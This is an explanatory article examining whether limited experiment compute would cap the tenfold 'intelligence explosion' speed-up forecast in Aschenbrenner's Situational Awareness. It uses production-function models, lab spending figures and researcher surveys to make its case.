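# Experiment compute as a limit on the intelligence explosion in Situational Awareness

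## The claim of a decade of progress in one year

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that would begin once AI systems could do the research that improves them. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and so on. Recent versions of the idea require only a program that can do the job of an AI researcher, which takes place almost entirely on a computer.

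In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the coming decade of AI, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) forecast that automated researchers could find in a year or less the improvements to AI algorithms that human researchers would need a decade to find. Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which requires large numbers of specialised chips, and the automated researchers would have no more chips for their tests than human researchers would. Aschenbrenner thought this was probably the most important bottleneck, but that progress would still be ten times faster.

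### The author and the essays

Aschenbrenner, who is German, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19. According to Sharon Goldman's 2025 profile of him in *Fortune*, he co-wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell as a student and then worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner says that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, that this was normal practice at OpenAI, and that the company really fired him over a memo criticising its security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

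Aschenbrenner released the essays on June 4, 2024, according to Trent Kannegieter's early critique, *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024). They run to 165 pages and were passed around by investors, technology founders and national security officials. At the same time, he launched a hedge fund of the same name to invest based on the forecast, and a spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that he kept almost all of his net worth in it. The fund sold most of its publicly traded holdings in a crisis in July 2026 and now manages more than $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

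Aschenbrenner had done research on the economics of growth, and he uses that field's tools to analyze how research effort turns into progress. He had also worked at a leading AI lab, but he states that the series rests on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. His figures for the speed-up are therefore estimates that do not rely on internal measurements.

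In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extrapolates past trends and concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He uses AGI to mean a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. In the next chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he assumes that system exists and asks what happens when a lab runs millions of copies of it.

### Counting in factors of ten

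Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and five are a factor of 100,000. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. The unit is convenient for quantities that grow by multiplication because successive gains, measured in OOMs, can be added.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less computation. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building language models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. For a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, rebalancing the two according to the Chinchilla scaling laws cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three or more, or about half an order of magnitude (OOM).

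Effective compute puts such gains on the same scale as chips. It is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

log₁₀(effective compute) = log₁₀(physical compute) + log₁₀(algorithmic efficiency)

A lab with ten times the chips and algorithms ten times as efficient has gained two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, so it can train a model that would otherwise have required 100 times the chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that chips and algorithmic efficiency each add about 0.5 OOMs a year. He separately counts further gains from "unhobbling", his term for techniques that make a finished model more useful, such as letting it reason step by step before it answers or giving it tools. He admits that these gains are hard to measure on the same scale.

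At 0.5 OOMs a year, ten years of algorithmic progress come to 5 OOMs. At ten times that pace, the same progress takes one year. "A decade in a year", "ten times the pace" and "5 OOMs in a year" are therefore the same forecast if the trend is 0.5 OOMs a year.

He had two main pieces of evidence for that trend. One came from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, where the computation needed for a given score fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021. The other was *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or 0.45 OOMs, close to his round number. Epoch's estimate is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites it as a halving time of 8.4 months across 231 models,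 with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. In OOMs, the interval is about 0.25 to 0.8 a year, so ten times the pace could mean 2.5 to 8 OOMs a year.

Later estimates mostly point to a steeper trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers models' capability from their scores on many tests, gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, or 0.8 OOMs, although its results range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold. A steeper trend would mean more progress in the year at a tenfold pace, but it wouldn't change the tenfold figure, which is a ratio between two speeds.

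Aschenbrenner compares a gain of 5 OOMs to the step from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4 in 2023, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. By his count, that step took 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute, of which about 3.5 to 4 came from physical computation and only 1 to 2 from better algorithms. In the forecast year, algorithms would have to supply all 5 OOMs. Effective compute is a measure that treats the two sources as interchangeable, but no lab has yet made a jump of that size with algorithms alone.

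### What Aschenbrenner concedes

A leading lab in 2024 employed a few hundred people on this research. Aschenbrenner expects the chips of the late 2020s to run the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, a figure he gets from the cost of generating text. He rounds the increase and expects "a 10x acceleration from a million times more research effort".

Situational Awareness already concedes most of the objection about experiment compute. It assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. If the pace of progress rose as a fixed power of research effort, the exponent would be one sixth, so doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by about 12%. The essay also states that limited compute for experiments will be the bottleneck, and it rules out an overnight explosion. Showing that a million times as many researchers cannot work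 a million times as fast therefore does not contradict it. The disagreement is over whether progress would speed up by a factor of ten, three, or hardly more than one.

In economic terms, Aschenbrenner's claim is that automated researchers would have to raise the marginal product of experiment compute at least tenfold, so that each additional hour on a chip yields at least ten times as much progress as it does for human researchers. He argues that they could learn more from small experiments, choose and prepare their experiments better, and find efficiencies that let the same chips do more. He does not derive the tenfold figure from these gains but offers it as a judgement, writing that he finds it "hard to believe" they could do worse.

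He tentatively expects a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, when AI does most of the engineering but has blind spots elsewhere, and of 3 times or more in 2027–28, when it can do over 90% of the research job. His timetable ends with a speed-up of ten times or more in 2028–29, after full automation.

Aschenbrenner also discusses bottlenecks other than compute. Some parts of a researcher's job may take longer to automate than the rest, and he guesses that relying on people for those parts would delay the whole process by a couple of years. Algorithmic efficiency must have a limit, since 25 more orders of magnitude would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations, but he thinks there is room for another five. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but he expects the size of the new workforce to outweigh this for at least a good number of orders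 of magnitude.

### What a lab uses its chips for

The phrase "limited compute" can mislead, because an AI company uses its chips for four things. It runs experiments, in which researchers train or modify models to test an idea. It does the very large final training runs that produce the next model for release. It serves customers, and once AI does research, it must also run the AI researchers. Experiment compute is the computation used for experiments alone.

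The four uses compete for the same chips. Aschenbrenner estimates that all the chips together could run 200 million human-equivalents, and he arrives at 100 million by setting half of the chips aside for experiments. This gives up little if experiments are the scarce input, since the hundred-millionth researcher adds very little. A lab in that position would keep moving chips to experiments from its AI researchers, and perhaps from its customers too. But it would soon run out of chips to move. If experiments already use a quarter of the chips, giving them the rest would only quadruple their share and would leave no researchers to design them.

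Final training runs are another obstacle because they take months, a long time in a year that is supposed to contain a decade of progress. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lab would do only a handful of them, each incorporating a large batch of discoveries. Or it could use one of its five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to speed up training, which would cut a 90-day run to nine days.

### What it means to fix the budget

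With a fixed experiment budget, meaning a constant stock of chips for experiments, a lab can still run more experiments if each one needs less computation. Suppose a test occupies 1,000 chips for a day, and researchers then find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation. The test now occupies 100 chips, so the lab can run ten at once on the chips it already has. It gets the full benefit only if the old test is still informative. If researchers have to test their ideas on ever larger models, the larger experiments use up some or all of the saving.

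In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the compute budget grows, at least in the years before the explosion. He expects effective compute to grow by about 5 OOMs in the four years after GPT-4, with two to three coming from more and better chips and about two from algorithms. On those assumptions, GPT-4's three-month training run would take about a minute at the end of 2027, and he concludes that automated researchers could run 100,000 experiments of GPT-4's size in a year. Much of his confidence that small experiments will suffice rests on this growth, because an experiment the size of 2023's biggest model would by then count as small.

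The growth in chips has kept up so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the increase in computation for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year, which would come to 2.8 OOMs over four years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates the growth in effective compute the same way Aschenbrenner does, and cites him for the method. It multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold, or one OOM a year.

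Aschenbrenner compares automated researchers with human researchers who have the same chips at the same date. A lab cannot add many orders of magnitude of hardware within a single year, so a fixed compute budget is a fair approximation of his scenario for the year of the explosion. Over a longer period, it is a much more restrictive assumption than any he makes.

A limit on compute may also undermine the trend that Aschenbrenner wants to multiply by ten. The 0.5 OOMs a year come from a period in which training compute for notable models grew about fourfold annually, and some algorithmic improvements bring larger gains in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured progress in language models between 2017 and 2023 to two improvements of this kind, the Chinchilla rebalancing and the earlier switch from recurrent networks to the Transformer,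 the design behind today's language models. The evidence is partly an extrapolation from smaller experiments. If the finding holds, a good part of the apparently steady progress came from a few old discoveries becoming more valuable as compute grew. If a lab's compute stopped growing, its algorithmic progress would then fall below 0.5 OOMs a year, before counting any contribution from automated researchers, and a tenfold speedup of that slower pace would produce less than 5 OOMs in a year.

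## Why more researchers may not mean faster research

AI research is mostly experimental. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model's design or training will help, so they test it by training a model with the change, which requires chips. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that people and chips limit each other, because each experiment needs both an idea and the chips to test it.

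If a lab replaced its few hundred researchers with 100 million automated ones but bought no more chips, it would have more ideas than it could ever test, and it could write the code for each test almost at once. But if the human researchers had already kept the chips busy, every experiment a new researcher started would delay another. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that the automated researchers might just be "sitting around waiting for their jobs to finish". Extra research labour, meaning thinking, coding and analysis, could change which experiments the lab ran and how well it ran them, but it could hardly change how many it ran.

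The objection grants that automated researchers would be as good as the best people. It would hold even if they cost nothing to run.

### The path of an idea through a lab

A researcher with an idea for a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, starts with a proposal that describes the change, why it might work and what earlier experiments suggest about it. The next step is writing the code. These steps need almost nothing except labour, and AI systems already do a lot of the coding. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI agents at the companies now write and run code and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

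Next the researcher trains two small models, one with the new optimiser and one without, which may take a few chips for a few hours. Labour is still the main constraint at this size. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), said that coding time usually holds up small experiments. If coding became much faster, a lab could run many more of them with little extra compute.

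An optimiser that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the lab repeats the comparison at larger sizes. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, takes about 100 times the computation. Careful programmers save less computation in these larger runs, because the lab has usually found most of the bugs in the small ones. Once a large run has started, researchers can stop it early if it goes badly, but otherwise they wait for it to finish.

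If the gain persists, the optimiser goes into the recipe for the next final training run, along with any other changes that have passed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that labs want to be confident in the recipe before they commit to a long and costly run.

Suppose a project takes six weeks of thinking and coding and four weeks of waiting for results. Infinitely fast researchers would finish it in four weeks instead of ten, which is 2.5 times faster. The lab could try to compensate by running many projects at once, but it would need enough chips for all of them. One of Forethought's interviewees said that experiments were already waiting for chips.

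Some improvements avoid the steps that need the most compute. An interviewee said that a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, more than a shortage of chips does. There was also a warning, unrelated to chips, that a very large staff might struggle to divide the work and slow itself down by reviewing one another's code.

Forethought asked the five researchers to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a total of 900 times the labour. The copies ran on separate chips, and the company's stock of chips for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, so the scenario allowed more experiments than a fixed supply of compute would. One researcher thought ten years of progress would then take four or five years, another said three or four, and a third said one or two.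 The other two considered different spans. One expected five years of progress in 18 months, and the other expected 60 years of progress in three years. These answers imply speed-ups of about 2 to 20 times, with a median of 3.3.

The answers of five people whom Forethought found through its own contacts are weak evidence, and the five stressed how unsure they were. Still, their middle answer matches Aschenbrenner's arithmetic. His forecast implies an exponent of one sixth, so 900 times the effort makes progress about three times faster. The researchers and Aschenbrenner could therefore both be right about their own scenarios. Extrapolating from 900 to a million times the effort is doubtful, though, because the exponent may change once labour is so plentiful that only chips are scarce.

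### Where the chips go

Developers spend most of their research computation on work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computation from investor documents reported on by The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training. It also reported $1 billion for research, but its accounts spread research costs over several years, and Epoch took the figure to mean about $2 billion spent in 2024. Epoch combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D), because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. It estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in total. For GPT-4.5, it based the estimate on the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting chips. For GPT-4o and the other models, it estimated the number of calculations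 and converted that into a cost using standard assumptions about rental prices and chip efficiency.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for two smaller Chinese developers, which had disclosed their R&D spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
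|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest is an upper limit on what these companies spent on experiments, since it also includes generating artificial training data, training models that were never released, and similar work. The figures also measure money rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or wait between runs. Automated researchers that never tire could fill some of those gaps, but it is unclear how much they would gain. One of Forethought's interviewees thought labs already use their chips very efficiently, especially for large experiments.

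On these numbers, OpenAI would have struggled to find more chips for experiments within the company. Cancelling every final training run in 2024 and no longer serving customers would have freed about $2.3 billion of computation, which is about half of the $4.5 billion it already had for other R&D. But with a budget of $4.5 billion, researchers who can get the same information from fewer or cheaper experiments could free up a lot of computation.

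Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in just the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Final training runs probably account for little of this. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At the prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume for the main stage of training, 10²⁶ calculations would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million.

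In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its computation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety research used 6% of Anthropic's computation for AI R&D, and 12% of the part where AI led the work, according to Park's Korean summary for the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). The figures don't separate experiments from final runs in the other 94%. METR, which evaluates AI models, had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computation between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion, according to Globaia. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log everything their chips do, including the hours and the type of work. Such a log could show how much computation goes into experiments, which outsiders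 currently have to estimate.

Staff cost far less than chips. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024, a seventh of Epoch's estimate for its R&D compute. The true gap is smaller, because AI companies also pay their researchers in shares. Companies might spend less on researchers because chips matter more, or because so few people can do the job. Automated researchers would end that shortage, and the first ones could be very valuable even if the hundred-millionth was not.

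### Bradbury's argument from academia

Aschenbrenner credits the most compelling version of the objection to a friend, the AI engineer James Bradbury. Bradbury asks why academics contribute so little to progress if more researchers would speed it up so dramatically. At least tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, yet perhaps a thousand people in the labs seem to produce most of the algorithmic progress at the frontier. Bradbury's explanation is that the academics don't have enough chips.

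Automated researchers would have even fewer chips each. Aschenbrenner expects a training cluster in 2027 equivalent to at least 10 million A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. If 100 million automated researchers shared 10 million A100s, each would have a tenth of the computing power of a doctoral student with a single A100.

Aschenbrenner replies that the head count is misleading. He counts only strong researchers, such as those at top universities, and arrives at thousands of academics, probably not many more than the labs employ in total. He could also have pointed out that, with the same exponent of one sixth, even 20 times as many researchers would make progress only about 65% faster, and five times as many about 30% faster, gains that would be easy to overlook. The small contribution of academics is therefore compatible with a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in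 researchers.

He also says academics have worked on the wrong things. Until recently, the vast majority did not study large language models. Those who do study them don't know what labs have learned about training at the frontier, so they may not recognize which problems matter. They may also compare a new method with a badly tuned version of the old one, so nobody can tell whether the new method is better.

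These explanations are plausible, but a shortage of chips may be part of the cause in each case. A university group that can't afford to train a large language model has a good reason to study something else, and tuning the old method properly takes many runs. Labs learned much of what they know from experiments that no university could have paid for. Even so, Aschenbrenner has a point, because automated researchers would work inside a lab and start with its knowledge. They wouldn't have to rediscover it, though they would need chips to add to it.

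His remaining answer is that academics are much weaker than automated researchers would be. No academic can work at 10 or 100 times human speed, read every paper on machine learning, or spend a decade checking each line of code. Speed alone does not answer the objection, which already assumes that labour is abundant. Wide reading and careful checking might answer it if they let a researcher learn more from each experiment or skip some experiments.

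Aschenbrenner does not mention that academics can't easily pool their chips for one large experiment, because they are spread over many universities with separate budgets. A lab's automated researchers would share a large stock of chips and could use all of it to test their best ideas. Dividing the chips by the number of researchers, as in the comparison with the doctoral student, therefore makes the automated researchers' position look worse than it is. Academia is good evidence that many able people with few chips achieve little at the frontier, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a lab that already has many chips adds researchers.

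### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Aschenbrenner offers Google DeepMind as a counterexample. In 2024 it was rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI, yet it did not seem to be making algorithmic progress much faster. He suggests that DeepMind should have been well ahead if compute determined the pace of progress.

The premise is a rumour, and it is difficult to check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the chips a developer uses from the chips it owns. Google owns a great many chips, but it also needs them for its other products and its cloud customers. DeepMind has also spread its research over more subjects than OpenAI, including biology and the weather, so its advantage may have been smaller in language models than overall. Since labs keep many of their methods secret, outsiders have to judge their algorithmic progress mostly from the models they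 release.

If the rumour was true, it would be evidence that chips alone are not enough. Bradbury can accept this, because if research needs both people and chips, a lab will gain little from extra chips without better researchers, or from extra researchers without more chips. The example would count against the more extreme view that the labs of 2024 already had all the researchers they could use. If DeepMind had more chips than its people could turn into progress, more or better researchers would have helped it, at least at first.

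Ideas also spread between companies, which makes any gap between them look smaller. Denain and Wu say this happens through published papers, rumours, studying a rival's model, and training on text that model produced. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI on R&D computation, but its models are poor evidence that a lab can advance the frontier on so small a budget, because others had already run many of the experiments it relied on. OpenAI may have similarly benefited from experiments run on DeepMind's chips.

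A fair test would change only the amount of research labour and hold knowledge, research topic and chips constant. Comparing academia with DeepMind falls far short of this, because people, knowledge and chips all differ. Even studying a single company that uses AI to speed up its staff doesn't isolate the effect of labour. As Tadepalli notes, a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them, so its labour and experiment compute tend to rise together.

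## How a fixed compute budget caps the speed-up

No AI company has added research labour while holding experiment compute fixed, but economists can model this case with a production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs. For AI research, the inputs are research labour (L) and experiment compute (K), and the output (Y) is the pace of algorithmic progress. Each equals 1 for a lab with its human staff and current chips. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up is then Y = 10, and the question is how large L must be to reach it while K stays at 1.

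How much a fixed compute budget limits the speed-up depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Kwa (2026), who applies these formulas to research at Anthropic, illustrates the two extremes with everyday goods. If labour and compute were like left and right shoes, which are useless without each other, a million times as many researchers would add nothing without more chips. If they were like butter and margarine, which can mostly replace each other, researchers could make up for any shortage of chips by thinking more.

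### The CES function

The CES function covers both extremes and everything between them. The letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This raises each input to the power ρ, takes a weighted average of the two results, and then undoes the power. The weight α measures how much compute matters at the starting point. With α = 0.5, 1% more chips would speed up progress by about 0.5%, and so would 1% more labour. The parameter ρ determines how far labour can replace compute. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means a σ below 1.

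The arithmetic is easiest with ρ = −1 and equal weights, because raising a number to the power −1 means dividing one by it. If labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, compute contributes 1 and labour contributes 0.1. Their average is 0.55, and dividing one by 0.55 gives a speed of 1.82. With 100 times the labour, the speed is 1.98. As labour grows without limit, its term approaches zero, the average approaches 0.5 and the speed approaches 2, so adding researchers can never more than double the pace.

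The earlier example of a project with six weeks of work and four weeks of waiting follows the same formula. Compute has a weight of 0.4, so the speed-up can be at most 1/0.4, or 2.5 times.

Every negative ρ has such a ceiling. As labour grows, its term shrinks towards zero and leaves only compute's term, so the speed approaches α^(1/ρ). For equal weights and ρ = −0.5, that is 0.5 to the power −2, or 4. The ceiling rises steeply as ρ gets closer to zero, and at zero it disappears. The formula can't be used at ρ = 0 itself, since it would require dividing by zero, but as ρ approaches zero it turns into the Cobb-Douglas function:

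Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here every doubling of labour multiplies the pace by the same factor. With equal weights, 100 times the labour makes progress ten times faster, and 10,000 times the labour makes it 100 times faster.

Tom Davidson lists the ceilings for equal weights in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table shows these ceilings and the speeds that the same formula gives for a thousand and a million times the labour.

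| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With a million times the labour, a σ estimate of 0.91 implies a speed-up about 20 times as large as an estimate of 0.71 does.

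### What a tenfold speed-up requires

Aschenbrenner accepts this way of thinking. In Situational Awareness, he calls research effort and experiment compute "complementary factors of production" and treats the bottleneck as a matter of degree. With equal weights, his tenfold speed-up from a million times the labour requires a ρ of about −0.29, or a σ of about 0.77. A lower σ would make the speed-up less than tenfold.

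At that value, the speed-up has a ceiling of only 10.6. The first millionfold increase in labour would achieve nearly all of it, and a second would raise the speed-up only from 10 to 10.6. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a tenfold speed-up from a million times the labour also fits a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of one sixth on labour, but there a second millionfold increase would raise the speed-up to 100.

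With 900 times the labour, the first curve gives a speed of about 7 and the second about 3. Forethought asked its five AI researchers to imagine the same increase in labour, and their median answer was 3.3. That is closer to the second curve, which eventually reaches a tenfold speed-up, but it also fits a CES function with equal weights and a ρ of −0.56, which has a ceiling of about 3.5. An estimate for only one amount of labour can't show whether the speed would keep rising slowly or had almost reached its limit.

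Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates the pace of algorithmic progress as:

pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means labour uplift, or how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. Kwa calculates from this formula that doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of 3.52. A tenfold pace takes an uplift of about 66, and a millionfold uplift would make progress about 2,000 times faster. If the formula held at that scale, Aschenbrenner's tenfold figure would be much too cautious.

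The formula probably doesn't hold that far. Greenblatt trusts it only while labour and compute grow less than about 30-fold. A 30-fold uplift in labour gives a pace of 6.5 times, so even a tenfold pace lies outside that range. He also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 on labour somewhat plausible. A tenfold pace requires a 27-fold uplift with an exponent of 0.7, and about a 2,150-fold uplift with 0.3.

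His formula covers algorithmic progress, which he thinks accounts for about two thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from training runs with more compute. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while training compute grew at its usual rate, overall AI progress would be about seven times faster.

### Why copies count for less than speed

A 66-fold labour uplift is worth much more than 66 times as many researchers, because the next step in research often depends on the last result. Someone who thinks 100 times faster can take the steps one after another, while a hundred people who start on the same day all face the first step together. Many of them will have the same idea, and they also have to find out what the others have learned. Economists call this loss from working in parallel the "stepping on toes" effect. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion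 be?* treats it as one of two factors that determine whether AI progress speeds up or slows down as it feeds back on itself. The other is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes by default that the value of extra coders grows with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many coders are then worth as much as the original staff working ten times faster. The exponent of one half is a guess, but the correction is large for any exponent well below one. With the square root, a millionfold increase in the number of researchers counts as a thousandfold increase, which under Greenblatt's formula makes progress 45 times faster instead of 2,000 times. With his lowest exponent, progress is only eight times faster. In the CES function with equal weights, a tenfold speed-up now requires a ρ of about −0.21 or closer to zero, whereas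 −0.29 was enough before the correction.

The correction also explains why Aschenbrenner's implied exponent of one sixth looks so much lower than Greenblatt's 0.55. Aschenbrenner's exponent applies to the number of researchers. Under the square-root rule, it corresponds to an exponent of one third on their speed, near the bottom of the range Greenblatt considers plausible. The exponents in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also apply to the number of researchers and are similarly low. Labour's share of the combined exponent is between 0.12 and 0.35, so a million times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of between 4 and 126. Kwa, who built the model, describes its parameters as educated guesses taken from other forecasts and from asking around.

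A lab that ran AI researchers could, to some extent, trade numbers for speed. Aschenbrenner estimates that running only a million copies would let each work at about 100 times human speed instead of five. Under the square-root rule, a hundred times as many copies would give a tenfold uplift, while making the existing copies a hundred times faster would give a hundredfold uplift, so the lab should choose speed wherever it can. This is an advantage over hiring people, who all think at about the same pace, but faster thinking does not shorten a training run.

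The AI Futures Model uses a CES function with a central ρ of about −0.15 and a plausible range that includes zero. According to METR, its designers rejected Cobb-Douglas because infinite compute would then produce infinite progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa finds this less absurd than they do. He adds that the choice hardly affects his own forecast, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models. The choice matters a great deal for a millionfold increase in labour, where, with equal weights, a ρ of −0.15 gives 46 times the original speed and Cobb-Douglas gives 1,000 times. Eli Lifland, one of the designers, is 90% confident that unlimited coding labour would make the pace of research between 2 and 201 times its present level, a range that includes nearly every position in the dispute.

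### Epoch AI's comparison with factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress by improving algorithms, with no growth in hardware. The argument uses an estimate of σ from manufacturing, because nobody had a good measurement for AI research. Epoch's earlier work had found such an explosion about as likely as not if researchers were the only input to research, a condition Epoch now thinks is probably false. Of the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledges that it doesn't show how far labour could replace them.

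The borrowed figure comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), which uses data on individual plants to estimate how easily American manufacturers exchange labour for capital, such as machines and buildings. The estimate counts both plants replacing workers with machines and business moving from plants that rely on workers to plants that rely on machines. Oberfield and Raval found a σ of about 0.7 that had been stable since 1970. The published version (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since the 1970s.

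With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 puts the ceiling at about 5. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6. With a σ of 0.5, the bottom of the newer range, the ceiling is 2. If AI research were like American manufacturing, automated researchers would speed up progress by at most two to five times, and Aschenbrenner's forecast would be too high by a factor of at least two.

Epoch goes further and concludes that a σ of 0.7 would make the explosion fizzle out before efficiency had improved by one order of magnitude (OOM). It doesn't show the calculation, and Davidson writes that he isn't sure where the claim comes from. A ceiling on speed does not limit the total gain. At five times Aschenbrenner's trend of 0.5 OOMs a year, efficiency would improve by 2.5 OOMs in the first year. For the explosion to end within one OOM, new ideas would also have to become much harder to find along the way, which may well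 happen but is a separate assumption.

The ceiling of 5 also depends heavily on the equal weights, though Davidson calls the weight less important than ρ. If compute has a weight of 0.3, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 is 17, so a tenfold speed-up is possible even with the manufacturing figure. If compute has a weight of 0.7, the ceiling is 2.3. Greenblatt considers these same two values somewhat plausible as exponents. Determining the ceiling therefore requires knowing both σ and how much a lab gains today from a few more chips compared with a few more researchers.

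Epoch also observes that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without causing an intelligence explosion. This is evidence about whether the remaining tasks slow down a researcher who codes faster, but it is only weak evidence about chips, and Epoch doesn't treat it as a direct measurement. Epoch calls all of its evidence low-quality and does not rule out that σ is 1 or higher in AI research.

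### Davidson's objections

Davidson has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling on the speed-up between about 2 and 100 times. He thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, and he has several reasons for trusting this range more than the economists' estimates.

One objection is that economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion involves many orders of magnitude. With twice the labour and equal weights, the manufacturing figure gives a speed of 1.38 and Cobb-Douglas gives 1.41. A study would need very good data to detect a difference of under 3%. Yet as labour grows, the manufacturing curve levels off at 5, while the Cobb-Douglas curve never levels off. Davidson adds that economists chose the CES function for its convenient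 theoretical properties and have never tested it over such a range. This is a strong objection, but it applies equally to Cobb-Douglas, so it leaves the ceiling unknown rather than showing that it is high.

Davidson also argues that substituting one input for another becomes easier with time. Most studies measure what happens soon after the mix of inputs changes, while Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth fairly well. In 2003 the economist Chad Jones suggested that this is because a firm that suddenly has more workers can't use them well with its existing methods, but eventually invents methods that suit the new mix. A lab with a million new researchers might likewise gain little at first and much more once it had reorganised its research around them. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems could do this in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if the lab has to run experiments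 to find out which new research methods work, because those experiments need chips too.

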